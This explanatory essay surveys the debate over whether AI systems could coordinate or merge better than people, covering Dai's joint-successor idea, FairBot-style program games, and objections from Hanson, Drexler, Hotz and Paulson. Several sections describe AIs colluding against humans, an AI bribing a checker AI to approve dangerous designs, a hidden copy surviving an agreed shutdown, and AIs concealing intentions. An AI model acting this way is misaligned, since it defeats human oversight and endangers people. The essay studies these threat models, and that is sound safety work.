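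Sometimes no weighting of two AIs' goals works. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) imagines one AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into staples. Each gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for example if they fight a ruinous war or each convert half the universe.

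A successor that gave the two goals equal weight would pursue whichever was more likely to succeed. If paperclips had a 99% chance and staples 98%, it would make only paperclips. The staple-making AI could foresee this and would refuse to merge. Both AIs might accept a coin toss between the goals, which would give each a chance of nearly one half. But an agent that maximizes expected utility never prefers a coin toss to the better of its two outcomes, so the successor would have no reason to toss the coin. Dai concluded that two AIs that are rational by the usual definition may be willing to merge only into one that is not.

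The joint successor can avoid this conclusion by tossing a coin at the start and from then on maximizing only one of the two utility functions, which is ordinary behaviour. The two AIs must hand over their resources before the toss, because otherwise the loser would back out. The two claimants who toss a coin for a throne face the same problem, and joint construction would solve it for the AIs.

By 2009 Dai had come to think that cooperative game theory, which assumes that players can enforce their agreements, was a better guide to mergers than averaging the AIs' goals. He argued that only a cooperative solution ensures that each AI gains enough to join.

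### Partners with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Dai gave an example in which they don't. Two AIs find a locked safe, and trying a combination costs $1. Each values the contents at 3 units and the best other use of $1 at 2 units. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind because they started from different assumptions.

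An AI acting alone expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from trying its guess, which is better than the 2 units from leaving the safe alone. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance and expect only 1.35 units from trying it, so it would leave the safe alone. Both original AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge. Pooling their information wouldn't help if they disagreed because of their starting assumptions.

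In 2017, Critch considered two players with different beliefs who build a machine to act for both of them. He showed that the machine must meet two requirements if no other policy is to look better to one player without looking worse to the other. It must judge how well an action serves each player by that player's own beliefs, not by an average of the two players' beliefs. It must also keep updating the weight it gives each player, multiplying it by the probability that the player had assigned to what the machine then observes. A player whose beliefs predict well therefore gains influence over time.

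In the safe example, a machine following these rules could try both combinations and use the contents for the AI whose guess was right. Each AI would again expect 2.7 units for its dollar, so it would no longer lose anything by merging.

The shift in weights can make both partners expect more than any fixed weights would give them. In the example with options X, Y and Z, suppose the two AIs start with equal weights and the successor will see the result of a test before choosing. The first AI thinks a positive result is 80% likely, and the second thinks it is 20% likely. If the result is positive, the weights of 0.5 and 0.5 are multiplied by 0.8 and 0.2, then scaled to add up to 1. They become 0.8 and 0.2, so the successor chooses X. After a negative result, the weights are reversed and it chooses Y. Each AI thinks it has an 80% chance of getting 10 units, so each expects 8, more than the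 7 it would get from Z.

In effect, the partners have bet their influence on their predictions. One of them will end up with nothing and would then prefer the 4 units it could have had by staying out, so the merger must be irreversible. Repeated bets can also reduce a partner's influence almost to zero. If ten separate tests like this one all gave the result that the first AI had thought 80% likely, its weight would be about a million times the other's.

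Dai had read Critch's result by 2019 and thought it complicated the details of a merger without undermining the idea. He replied that if AIs can merge, they will use decision procedures that are "closed under" merging, meaning that two agents of a given kind merge into another agent of that kind. He suspected that updateless decision theory, which he had proposed, might already have this property. An agent that follows this theory uses its starting beliefs to choose a plan for every possible observation, and then keeps to it.

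The suggestion fits the example well. Before the test, each AI can use its own beliefs to score a complete plan such as "X if positive, Y if negative". An updateless successor would carry out the plan with the highest weighted sum of scores. The apparent shift in its weights would be part of the plan it had followed from the start. Dai said he had not spent much time on the question, and he set aside uncertainty about the results of calculations an agent has not yet done, which Critch's result also ignores.

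### Consequences for law and for AIs that people can correct

Dai's 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, considers what would follow if AIs could merge. One consequence concerns Hanson's hope for how people might fare among far more capable machines. He compared people to retirees choosing a country to live in, who have few skills to offer and mostly need the inhabitants to respect property. He thought people could live comfortably on what they owned if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same law that they applied to people. He therefore favoured helping today's legal institutions survive into the age of AI.

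This hope still appears in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of an AI risk podcast. Host Daniel Filan sums up a future in which AIs do basically all the work and people live on the proceeds of land or companies. In this future, the human system of property rights expands to include AIs during decades when they still have to work with people.

Dai was replying to Hanson when he doubted that AIs able to merge would need law. Hanson's retirees are safe because the inhabitants need property law to deal with each other, but a single merged agent would have no such dealings. Even if several large AIs remained separate, they could enforce their agreements by joint construction and would not need courts that also hear people's claims. Dai thought that, to the extent that AIs can do this, efforts to preserve human law for their use are likely to be futile.

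The argument does not imply that merged AIs would harm people. If one of the original AIs cared about human welfare or human property, the successor would inherit that concern, with whatever weight that AI had negotiated for it. Decades of shared law might also give people time to act before a merger. But after a merger, people's safety would depend on the goals and bargaining power of particular AIs rather than on a general need for law.

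The other consequence concerns corrigible AIs, which let people shut them down or change how they work. Dai argued that a corrigible AI seemingly could not merge with one that is not corrigible. If the successor had an off switch, the other AI would be placing its goals at the mercy of people it had never agreed to obey. If the successor had none, the corrigible AI would have helped remove the human control it was designed to preserve.

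Two corrigible AIs could face the same obstacle if they answered to different people. Their overseers might agree on a shared off switch but would have to negotiate who could use it and when, and human negotiation is one of the things merging was supposed to avoid.

If merging is a large advantage, AIs that cannot merge will fall behind those that can. Many researchers hope to find safety methods that leave an AI able to compete with less safe ones. Dai argues that such methods must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs. For example, an AI might match its rivals at every task but still fall behind because its off switch prevented it from joining their mergers.

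## The case that AIs will have no special advantage in cooperating

In 2019 Dai wrote that AIs would coordinate far more easily than people, and Robin Hanson replied in a comment that the claim seemed "implausible on its face". Hanson said he was open to argument but would stay sceptical until he heard a good one. Other sceptics have given more specific reasons. The objections below do not depend on whether anyone can read a neural network, so most of them would apply even to AIs with tidy source code.

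### Shared goals and poor coordination

Hanson's remark about people with perfectly matching values was part of a wider point that many factors besides values influence coordination. Two rescuers who both want only to find a lost hiker may still search the same valley, because neither knows where the other has gone. Dai asked what the other factors were, since he thought most real-world coordination costs come from differences in values. One of his examples was large companies. Shirking, infighting and red tape get worse as a company grows, and nobody can enforce an agreement for everyone to stop.

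Another reader suggested some of the missing factors. Besides sharing values, people must know that their values match, know that the others are willing to cooperate, and understand what they would gain. Mutual transparency would provide much of this knowledge, because an AI that could read another's goals and decision rule would know whether their goals matched and whether the other would cooperate. It would help the rescuers less, because they need to keep track of each other's changing plans.

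Dai also had a more general answer, which does not rely on merging or any other particular mechanism. Human minds are a small sample of the minds that could exist, and AI designers, or evolution among AIs, will sooner or later explore many more. Some of those minds are bound to coordinate much better than people do. Designers and selection will favour that ability because it is a competitive advantage. Dai allowed that they might have to trade some of it for something else, but he saw no specific reason to expect this.

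The same reader objected that evolution does not reliably favour cooperators, since an animal that eats shared food and gives nothing back does better than one that shares. Dai replied that he meant only cooperation with some way of ensuring that it is mutual, as in a merger. That deals with the freeloaders, but his general answer now needs a working mechanism for ensuring that cooperation is mutual. It also matters who selects the AIs. A company choosing an AI to negotiate for it wants good terms, and may have no use for one that merges readily with its rivals.

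Another objection was that greater intelligence should improve cheating as much as cooperation. Dai agreed that superintelligent AIs would be much better than people at cheating people. He saw no reason to think they would be better at cheating each other, because the intended victims would also be better at detecting it. But if lying and lie detection improve at the same rate, AIs will trust each other about as well as people do now. For AIs to cooperate better than people, something has to give lie detection an advantage over lying, and readable code is the main candidate.

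### Software that can copy itself and hide

People have bodies, which makes it hard for them to hide from a government or stay anonymous after breaking an agreement. One commenter on Dai's post argued that a program able to copy itself anywhere in the world might break an agreement and disappear much more easily. The commenter added that AIs could vary far more than people in their goals and ways of thinking, which would make it harder for them to predict each other. Dai thought his answer to Hanson applied here too: a wide enough search will find minds that coordinate well, even if the average AI has difficulty doing so.

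His own scheme for joint construction is a more direct reply. Punishment matters when someone can gain by cheating first, but under this scheme the two AIs hand over their resources before the cooperative plan begins. However, an AI could give up its machines, shut down as agreed, and leave a hidden copy of itself running elsewhere. That copy would own nothing, but it would know everything the original knew, including whatever the other AI had revealed during construction.

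How much this matters depends on what gives an AI its power. Data centres and factories are hard to hide, so a court or another AI could still seize them. An AI whose power came mostly from knowledge and skill would be much harder to hold to a bargain.

Copying can also make cooperation easier. A developer can run millions of copies of one model and give them all the same further training. People have nothing comparable, and this may be the clearest advantage AIs have. But the advantage comes from the copies' shared origin, and they would have it even if they couldn't inspect each other. It gives AIs from rival developers no reason to trust each other.

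### AIs with different owners

Rival developers would also have little reason to let their AIs inspect each other. A commenter raised this objection to an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on the risks of AI, which argued that AIs acting together could defeat humanity. The commenter expected companies to run most AIs and to watch them closely, largely with the help of other AIs. A company has an obvious motive to use every available interpretability tool on its own systems, but it is much less clear why it would let a competitor's AIs inspect them. An AI's owner would then know far more about it than any potential ally did, and an uprising by AIs from different companies would be unlikely.

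Karnofsky replied that this assumes techniques powerful enough to make an AI act as its company intends, and that researchers do not agree that such techniques will exist. The commenter answered that the argument only needs to assume that the difficulty of creating trust between AIs is linked to the difficulty of overseeing them. Almost every proposed way for AIs to trust each other would also help the people who oversee them. For example, if AIs conspired by email, an overseer could read the messages, or pose as an AI and ask about the plan.

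A method that lets one AI verify another's goals could let a company verify them too, in which case mutual transparency would give AIs no special advantage in cooperating with each other. AIs could still have an advantage if they understood things about each other that people and their tools could not. One participant thought that an AI substantially smarter than the interpretability tools would outmanoeuvre them. Another asked why people, with help from AIs, would not keep improving the tools. Neither gave evidence about whether AIs or the tools would improve faster.

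Owners might also choose to let their AIs inspect each other. Two companies could let their purchasing agents read each other's instructions if this spared them a long negotiation. The owners would then be parties to the arrangement and share in its benefits, unlike in an alliance among AIs that leaves people out.

### Growth by degrees

Matthew Barnett, who forecasts the development of AI, accepts that some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than people can. But he expects this ability to grow gradually and vary between AIs, and he doesn't think it will come automatically with greater intelligence. He thinks people will hand control of the world to AIs when AIs are only modestly better than people at coordinating, and far from perfect at it. If he is right, people will never face a perfectly united bloc of AIs while still in charge themselves.

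One reply was that gradual growth can still end with AIs that act as a single agent. Barnett answered that power would then concentrate gradually too, so people would see it happening, notice the harm before it became extreme, and be able to pull back if the downsides of further coordination looked too great.

His answer assumes that the effects grow as smoothly as the ability does, and they may not. Suppose a plan needs twenty AIs to keep their word, and each does so independently. All twenty will keep their word about 12% of the time if each is 90% reliable, and about 82% of the time if each is 99% reliable. An observer who saw many such plans fail might conclude that the danger was remote, when a fairly small improvement in reliability would make most of them succeed. Pulling back also requires that people still have the power to do so, and that no company or country gains by refusing.

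Even Barnett thinks gradual change could be unsafe. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, the AI researcher Kulveit quotes an earlier comment in which Barnett describes the story of AI doom he finds most likely. It begins with systems that become "progressively and incrementally more capable" in almost every respect.

Barnett also expects law to survive. He argues that agents with different values and unequal power tend to develop systems of law, compromise and trade, because even the powerful usually lose less this way than by going to war. A group of AIs that coordinates especially well would not necessarily destroy that system. A commenter on Dai's post had drawn a less comforting comparison with European powers, which fought each other constantly yet divided up much of Africa and Asia more or less peacefully. A Native American who expected to be safe under whatever rules kept the peace among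 Europeans would have been disastrously wrong. The Europeans only had to cooperate with each other better than with the people they colonized, and they were never close to being a single agent.

Hanson has since argued that because people already stage coups against each other, AI coups should worry us only if there is some special reason, such as Yudkowsky's expectation that AI will advance in large jumps. A critic in *Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*, a forum discussion of Hanson's essay, replied that Paul Christiano and many others expect no such jumps but still worry about AI coups. Human coups also show that plotters can seize power without any special means of trusting each other. An alliance of AIs might therefore be dangerous even if Hanson is right that AIs have no special talent for cooperation.

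### Drexler's demand for explicit assumptions

Some AI safety researchers assume that several superintelligent AIs would inevitably collude and act as one. In 2015 Christiano asked for the premises behind this assumption to be made explicit. In 2022 Eric Drexler wrote that he had still seen no explicit argument for it.

Drexler thought that how easily AIs can collude depends on their circumstances. Collusion is easiest among a few similar AIs that can talk freely, deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others do. It is harder among many AIs with different histories and opposed tasks, especially if each makes a single decision and can communicate only through narrow channels. Collusion is also easier if the AIs know that their circumstances are favourable, and if their plan can survive a few defectors.

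A plan's chance of success depends heavily on how many defectors it can tolerate. In the example of twenty AIs that are each 90% reliable, a plan that needs all of them succeeds about 12% of the time, but a plan that needs any fifteen succeeds about 99% of the time. One commenter noted that authoritarian rulers keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough supporters for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people. Both can be right, because a larger group makes it easier to find enough supporters but harder to keep a secret that any member could reveal.

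Yudkowsky answered Drexler with what he called the standard argument. If twenty entities much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, he wrote, there is "a certain hubris" in imagining that people could get them to defect. They might find a strategy that no human had thought of. He also suggested that each AI could simulate a range of AIs it might be facing, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. People could not join in, because they cannot model the AIs well enough. If they could model them that well, they would not need to set AIs against each other, since they could negotiate with a single AI or build one they knew would cooperate.

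Drexler objected that dismissing a promising approach takes "something like a theorem" and that general remarks about smart entities are not enough. Yudkowsky conceded that there would be no formal proof, and that there must be some possible set of twenty superintelligences in which one would defect. He could also believe that relatively weak AIs might fail to cooperate.

Drexler and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about what a superintelligent AI is. Drexler treats intelligence as a property of a system, like skill at prediction, and argues that a system could perform a task at a superintelligent level without having goals of its own. Yudkowsky's argument applies only to AIs that prefer some outcomes to others, because a system with no preferences has nothing to gain from a deal. His premise that all twenty AIs could do better by cooperating is therefore one of the explicit assumptions Drexler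 had asked for.

Agents may fail to cooperate even when they know that cooperating would benefit them all. Fearon's two gunslingers would both prefer peace, but neither can safely trust the other. Intelligence helps only if there is some way to make a promise credible and the AIs can find it. Yudkowsky expects that they can. The programs and mergers described earlier make this more plausible but don't establish it.

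### Alliances that end in betrayal

A participant in the discussion with Drexler and Yudkowsky doubted that AIs would gain much from cooperating. The participant argued that two AIs with plans for the whole universe want incompatible things, so whatever one gains, the other loses. They might join forces for a while, but only until one was strong enough to overpower the other.

In replies that Yudkowsky endorsed, another participant, TekhneMakre, asked whether two such AIs would rather die together or toss a coin to decide which of them gets the universe. The answer depends on what each AI wants. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the value of an outcome to the first AI and then to the second.

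| Outcome | If their goals are exact opposites | If each cares only about what it controls |
|---|---|---|
| First AI controls the universe | 1 and −1 | 1 and 0 |
| Second AI controls the universe | −1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Both AIs die | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| They toss a coin for control | 0 and 0 on average | 0.5 and 0.5 on average |

AIs that care only about what they control both prefer the coin toss to death, but AIs with exactly opposite goals gain nothing from it, so a shared threat gives them no reason to help each other. Yudkowsky thought that exact opposites might defect against each other, but that making such a pair would take far more control over an AI's goals than anyone has.

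The first participant replied that the two AIs would almost never both die, because one side nearly always wins a war. If the only possible outcomes are that one AI wins or the other does, one's gain is always the other's loss, even when each cares only about what it controls. TekhneMakre answered that war also burns resources, which leaves less for the winner. The AIs have more to gain from a deal if each values the first half of the universe more than the second, because both would then prefer an even split to a coin toss for the whole. On these assumptions, both AIs could gain from a deal, but the stronger one may still break it later.

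George Hotz, a programmer and well-known hacker, predicted in a debate with Yudkowsky in August 2023 that AIs would go on defecting against each other forever. People fight wars against each other, he said, so why would a war be between people and machines? A commenter on the debate described how this might happen, starting with ten AIs that agree to defeat humanity, share the spoils and never betray each other. Nine of them then decide that the tenth has goals too different from theirs, and they destroy it. The survivors swear loyalty again, and the process repeats.

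In this story, the AIs betray each other only after defeating people, so the betrayals would protect people only if the AIs foresaw them and never formed the first alliance. An AI that expected to be betrayed might well stay out, but if people were about to shut it down, even a temporary ally could be worth having. Another reader of the debate questioned why the AIs would remain separate. If they didn't care about staying separate, they could merge, leaving no ally to betray.

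Hotz's deeper objection was to the claim that AIs can solve a prisoner's dilemma played once. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, posted as geohot (2023), he said he was 99% sure that two complex systems in the real world cannot do this in limited time. He argued that each player wants to defect after persuading the other to cooperate. He accepted that researchers had shown cooperation to be possible for programs such as FairBot, but he could not see how practical AIs would find the necessary proofs about each other. He added that his source code is the last thing he would give to someone he was negotiating with.

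FairBot can safely defect against programs it cannot analyse, but that does not answer Hotz's point about limited time. In the debate, Yudkowsky replied that superintelligent AIs would have strong reasons to find a solution and would be smart enough to do so. Hotz also argued that AIs able to cooperate in this way must have solved alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligent AI could solve that problem, which he called difficult but not impossible.

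A commenter suggested how AIs reluctant to share their source code could still cooperate. Each AI can write a simple program to negotiate for it, and the two programs can meet in a closed setting that reveals only their verdict. People could use such programs too, so the method would give AIs no special advantage. But a critic pointed out that AIs in rebellion would have no neutral authority to enforce the verdict. Each could send an honest negotiator with no information about its real plans, collect the concessions, and break the deal later. The commenter replied that AIs could learn which verdicts others will respect, as they learn any other fact. Each AI would then again have to predict the conduct of the other AI, not just of its negotiator.

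Hotz thought the disagreement depended on whether future AIs will look more like formal systems or like "inscrutable weight matrices". He expected them to look like weight matrices, probably forever, and thought this was good.

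## How the argument was restated for neural networks

Advanced AI systems were usually built from weight matrices well before Hotz predicted that they would continue to be. This was a problem for both original mechanisms, because FairBot needs an opponent whose code allows short proofs, Dai's merger needs two utility functions to average, and a trained network may have neither. From 2019 onwards, people who believed that AIs would cooperate unusually well mostly kept that conclusion and proposed other arguments for it.

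### Goals that nobody wrote down

One commenter on Dai's 2019 post agreed that a sufficiently advanced AI might behave as if it maximized a utility function, but objected that the function could be embedded in a neural network in a form that is hard to write out. Similarly, a taxi driver's routes might fit a formula that trades time against fuel, even though the driver doesn't know the formula and couldn't explain it to a colleague. The reader who summarized the post for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, called the assumption of explicit utility functions the argument's biggest weakness.

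Dai had expected this, and said he had mentioned utility functions only as an example. In his view, two AIs would not need to write out their goals if they could isolate the parts of their networks that encode those goals. Each part would take in a description of an outcome and return a score. A successor could run both parts and look for the plan with the highest weighted average score, even if nobody understood how either part worked.

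He added that the AIs would probably still have to look inside the networks to settle the weights. An example with two plans shows why the scores are not enough.

| Plan | First network's score | Second network's score | Plain average | Average after dividing the second score by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 20 | 10.45 | 0.55 |
| Q | 0.2 | 60 | 30.1 | 0.4 |

The successor chooses Q if it averages the raw scores, and P if it first shrinks the second network's scores to a similar range. Rescaling doesn't change either network's choices, so no one can tell from their past choices which scale is fair, and each AI has a reason to argue for the one that suits it. The networks must also give sensible scores to plans unlike any in their training. A successor that searches very widely may find a plan that scores highly only because neither network learned to judge anything like it.

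It might also be impossible to separate a network's goals from the rest of it. Dai replied that other AIs, nearly as intelligent, would have cleanly separable goals, and that these AIs would outcompete the rest because they could merge. This is weaker than the original claim that AIs in general will be able to merge, and it assumes that making an AI's goals separable would not reduce its ability much. The first such AI would also gain nothing from its design until it had a partner to merge with.

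Another reader expected anything designed to have much cleaner internal workings than a human mind. That may be true of a program, but nobody designs the internal workings of a trained network in that way. A sceptic in the same discussion noted that no known intelligence can inspect its own utility function, and saw little reason to think that an AI could show another AI any evidence of its intentions beyond its behaviour.

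### The brain-scan comparison

In 2023 Paulson asked why AIs would coordinate better with each other than with people, and better than people do with each other. He thought each of the usual answers applied to people about as well as to AIs. If AIs have no explicit utility functions, he argued, it is not much more plausible that they could merge them than that people could. He compared AIs reading each other's source code to people coordinating by MRI scan. Some writers expected AIs to have similar aims because they had similar training, but Paulson thought this was even more true of people. An AI could also test a copy of another AI in many situations, but it would have to contain the copy securely, which he expected to be as hard for AIs as for people.

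An AI that shares its weights hands over more than a person who shares a brain scan, because the weights are complete and exact and the recipient can run them, while a scan is a blurred picture of a brain at work. So far, though, complete access has not brought much understanding. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that neuroscientists know more about the brains of AI researchers than those researchers know about their AIs, even though no neuroscientist can record every neuron. Its example of a readable machine is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have fully explained what any number inside it meant and predicted with some confidence how changing that number would change its play.

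Paulson was therefore right about what people can read, at least as of 2025, but his comparison does not settle what a much more capable AI could read. His critics first answered that sufficiently intelligent AIs would solve interpretability or find another way around the obstacle.

One of them asked him to imagine that, instead of chatbots, the world ran on billions of copies of a scan of the mathematician John von Neumann's brain, and that the copies decided it would be better if they were in charge. Paulson thought the copies would not decide anything collectively, because cooperating even with a near-copy of yourself is not trivial, and that most would end up working for some group of people. But he agreed that people could lose control of the world even to AIs that were not particularly good at coordinating. He had only wanted to question the claim that AIs would be particularly good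 at it.

### Dai's answer in 2023

Dai gave Paulson two replies. In the more modest one, he said that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate and then jointly build successors whose values are a compromise between their own. He expected this to take far fewer resources and be more effective for AIs than the nearest human equivalent, which he suggested might be having and raising children together.

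The comparison with children had come up in 2019, when Dai pointed out that parents hand over their resources as late as possible, whereas the AIs he described would do so at once. Another reader mentioned that noble families often arranged marriages to avoid damaging conflicts. But a child's values can drift far from what the two families agreed.

A successor that is itself a neural network might drift too. In the 2008 version of the merger, the two AIs could load a program that both had read. To build a network, they would have to train the agreed values into it, and Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that there is no known way to use training signals to point an AI's goals at particular things in the world. Even if both AIs watched every step of the training and neither could cheat, they might still not know what goals the resulting network would have. They would therefore need to have solved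 a large part of the alignment problem before they could train a successor together, much as Hotz said in his debate with Yudkowsky.

Dai's bolder reply was that AIs will probably acquire a utility function, or some other stable, explicit representation of their values, as they repeatedly improve themselves. He argued that they are likely to do so because it would protect them against manipulation and gradual changes in what they want. It would also make coordination easier. If he is right, AIs would lack a utility function only at an early stage of their development.

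Many people have expected advanced AIs to resemble utility maximizers for a related reason. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for each swap to something it prefers. After three swaps it holds what it started with and is $3 poorer. The argument is that advanced AIs will act as if they maximize expected utility, because an AI that does so can't be exploited in this way. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) sets out the argument and concludes that it fails.

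That does not refute Dai, who appealed to manipulation and drifting values as well as losing trades. But even a sound version of the exploitation argument would show only that an AI behaves, as the taxi driver does, as if it had a utility function, whereas merging requires one that the AI can find and hand over.

Competition might also discourage AIs from putting their goals in order. Hotz remarked that even AIs much better than him at programming will write bugs, because a programmer who writes none is working too slowly and will lose to rivals. An AI that stopped to order its goals might lose for the same reason, unless the partners it gained were worth the delay.

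Dai noticed that his own replies implied an advantage for AIs with simple values, such as one whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such an AI would find it easier to make its goals explicit and to build them into a successor than an AI that had faithfully absorbed the complex mix of things people care about. He thought this looked like bad news for AI risk.

### Readable negotiators for unreadable AIs

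The negotiator programs discussed after Hotz's debate in August 2023 make it unnecessary to know what is inside a network. If two AIs play a program game through such negotiators, only the negotiators have to be readable, and nobody has to prove a theorem about the AIs that wrote them. The proposal's main defender cited work by Critch and colleagues on institutions, and thought that formal company bylaws could serve the same purpose as code.

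Only this restatement lets the results about FairBot carry over to neural networks unchanged. Two networks that understand nothing about each other can each submit a FairBot, and the two FairBots will cooperate.

The outcome then depends on whether the programs control the stakes. If the programs make the moves themselves, for example because they control an account that holds both sides' money, each AI gets its 3 points. If they only announce "both cooperate" and leave the AIs to carry it out, each AI is back in the original game, where it gains by not cooperating. Negotiators can therefore handle payments or access to computers, which an AI can put under a program's control beforehand, but they are much less useful for a promise not to attack next year.

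The defender conceded most of this. To expect an AI to respect the result, others still have to know something about the AI or the incentives acting on it. The defender treated this as a separate problem from the prisoner's dilemma, which is logically fair. But readable source code was supposed to solve this problem, and the proposal does not.

Another participant doubted that anyone had a negotiator fit for real use. Such a program would have to be nearly impossible to exploit, do at least as well in practice as less cautious rivals, and run in a reasonable time. Ideally, it would also cope with opponents who made different predictions about the effects of their actions. The first requirement is not enough on its own, because a program that always defects meets it. The participant recalled a prisoner's dilemma tournament in 2013 in which some people had tried to enter FairBot and its relatives.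 A program that moved at random won, though many of the entries had faults. Since people had found it hard to write working programs, the participant suggested a new tournament in which strategies would be written in plain English and a language model would work out each one's move.

### Prediction in place of proof

Yudkowsky argued instead that very capable minds don't need proofs. In June 2022 he described AIs that reason about probability distributions over each other's code, so that each acts on its best estimate of what the other will do. The AIs might need to know little about each other. In one of his examples, people ask one AI to design tiny machines and a second AI to check the designs for danger. The designer secretly wants staples and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer can't tell what the checker wants, but it can commit to sharing half the universe with any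 agent that checks its designs, provided the designs are approved. This gives the checker a reason to approve a dangerous design.

The checker must be able to verify that the commitment is real, which Yudkowsky thought no human-level mind could do. He offered a second version for readers who distrusted such reasoning. In it, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its plans, and a superhuman checker can see that this superintelligence will divide the universe between the two AIs. The checker doesn't have to understand the designer, because it inspects new code that the designer wrote for it to read. Yudkowsky therefore described a way to avoid reading networks in the same 2022 list in which he called them inscrutable.

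In 2023, Hotz asked how inscrutable matrices could ever cooperate. Yudkowsky did not accept that superintelligences would look like inscrutable matrices, though he noted that anything might look like that to a person. He expected that, by default, AI similar to today's language models would become capable enough to rewrite its own code, but he was not certain and mentioned that some AIs might be too weak to do so.

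In a later forum discussion, one participant called knowledge of source code a technical assumption that makes the mathematics of toy examples work. The participant argued that AIs will learn about one another as they learn about everything else, by building models from data, and that a good enough predictive model may be about as useful to an AI as a copy of the code. The participant thought this applied particularly well to systems like modern chatbots, because they are mostly learned models themselves and have no source code in any useful sense.

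This version requires far less than Barasz and colleagues' did, but it gives up FairBot's guarantee against exploitation. A model built from past behaviour is least reliable at predicting a betrayal with no precedent. *AGI Ruin* warns that an AI with a strategic grasp of its situation can choose its visible behaviour in order to deceive, so observers cannot determine what it wants from its behaviour alone. Yudkowsky was warning people about AIs smarter than they are, but two AIs of equal ability would face a milder form of the same problem unless they could also look inside each other.

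The other participant in that discussion made a similar complaint. People cooperate partly because nobody can do everything alone and partly because they like having friends. An AI that can copy itself onto any available hardware may not need partners, and it will value friendship only if its makers have mostly solved alignment or been lucky. Incentives can hold such an AI to an agreement only while it has no way to evade it.

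### What each side holds in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares gave their fullest list of mechanisms in 2025, in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* on the If Anyone Builds It website. They suggest that two AIs might inspect each other's minds to check whether they are honest. If that proves hard, the AIs might redesign themselves so that each can see the other is trustworthy, or oversee the construction of a third AI that both trust. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could not take part, because people could neither propose a trustworthy design nor recognize one that would cheat them. They call it a hard question whether there will be several comparable AIs. They also think AIs would leave people out of their deals even without these methods, because people would have too little power to be worth including.

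The redesign route is the newest part of the list, and it conflicts with another warning in *AGI Ruin*, that training an AI until a detector stops finding bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts the detector misses. An AI that changed itself until it passed its partner's inspection would be doing the same thing, perhaps on purpose. To avoid this, the AI would have to rebuild itself on a plan that both sides already understood, which would make it very close to a jointly built successor.

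Some sceptics have moved towards this position for the most capable AIs. The participant who doubted that AIs would keep their agreements thought that reading a system based on a learning network could never show it to be perfectly trustworthy, but admitted that superintelligences might still be likely to cooperate. In another exchange, a sceptic accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to make useful deals with each other, while people might not be. This sceptic still maintained that a few people with something credible to offer could compete for an AI's cooperation, and that AIs would communicate with each other no better than with people. Yudkowsky had already conceded in his argument with Drexler that weaker AIs might fail to cooperate. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore about AIs around or somewhat above human level.

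*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) had already taken a middle position. It expects AIs to have better tools for cooperation than people and so to cooperate more with each other than with people, and it observes that the United States constitution works only because politicians have a limited ability to collude. It leaves open whether Yudkowsky's picture or a more hopeful one is closer to the truth. In January 2026, Beren Millidge still considered a fairly stable world of many AIs, partly competing and partly cooperating, a real possibility even after AI has transformed the world.

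Others think AIs could cooperate without inspecting one another. The person who drew the concession about useful deals expected AIs planning a takeover to make sure each kept some bargaining power afterwards, rather than rely on one another's promises. If they could do that, unreadable weights would not prevent cooperation. In the discussion of *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, one reader offers a more hopeful argument, in which AIs that partly share human goals form a coalition around those goals and the remaining AIs may form a rival one. But members of the first coalition would have to tell real allies from AIs that only pretended to share human goals, so they would again need to see inside other AIs.

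Hanson does not appear to have revised his 2019 view. He objected that even minds with the same values can coordinate badly. This objection did not depend on utility functions, so he had no reason to revise it for neural networks. Christiano, who helped write the FairBot paper, does not appear to have restated its results for neural networks.

The objection was still current in 2026. Joey Marcellino noted on a forum that people had written a great deal about superintelligences proving things about each other's source code. But this "source code" would probably be a neural network, he wrote, and it was not at all clear that any feasible amount of computation could produce such proofs. Someone replied with a guess that superintelligences deep into an intelligence explosion, a period in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, may not be neural networks.

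If the guess is right, Marcellino's objection may not apply to the AIs that Yudkowsky has in mind. But a new kind of AI would be readable only if someone designed it to be. The guess also leaves out the neural networks that come first, which would do much of the work of inventing their replacements. Rival networks that wanted to share control of those replacements would have to reach and keep an agreement while their own weights were still hard to read.

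## What a network's weights reveal about its future choices

Someone who has a network's weights can run it on any input and see its output. But an agreement has to hold in situations nobody has tried, and running the network on some inputs does not establish what it will do on others.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token messages, so tests can cover almost none of them. If the recipient tests a million of these messages at random and none leads to a betrayal, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million such messages would. This helps against faults that occur at random, but much less against an AI that would break the agreement in only one kind of situation, such as when its partner has become too weak to retaliate.

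### Why weights are not the whole agent

A language model's weights turn the text it has received into a probability for each possible next token. Other software then picks a token, often at random, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so the same weights can give different answers to the same question. The text includes the owner's instructions, the system's saved notes and whatever its tools return, such as web pages or messages from other AIs. Two systems with identical weights may behave in opposite ways if one is instructed to honour an agreement and the other to break it when that is to its advantage.

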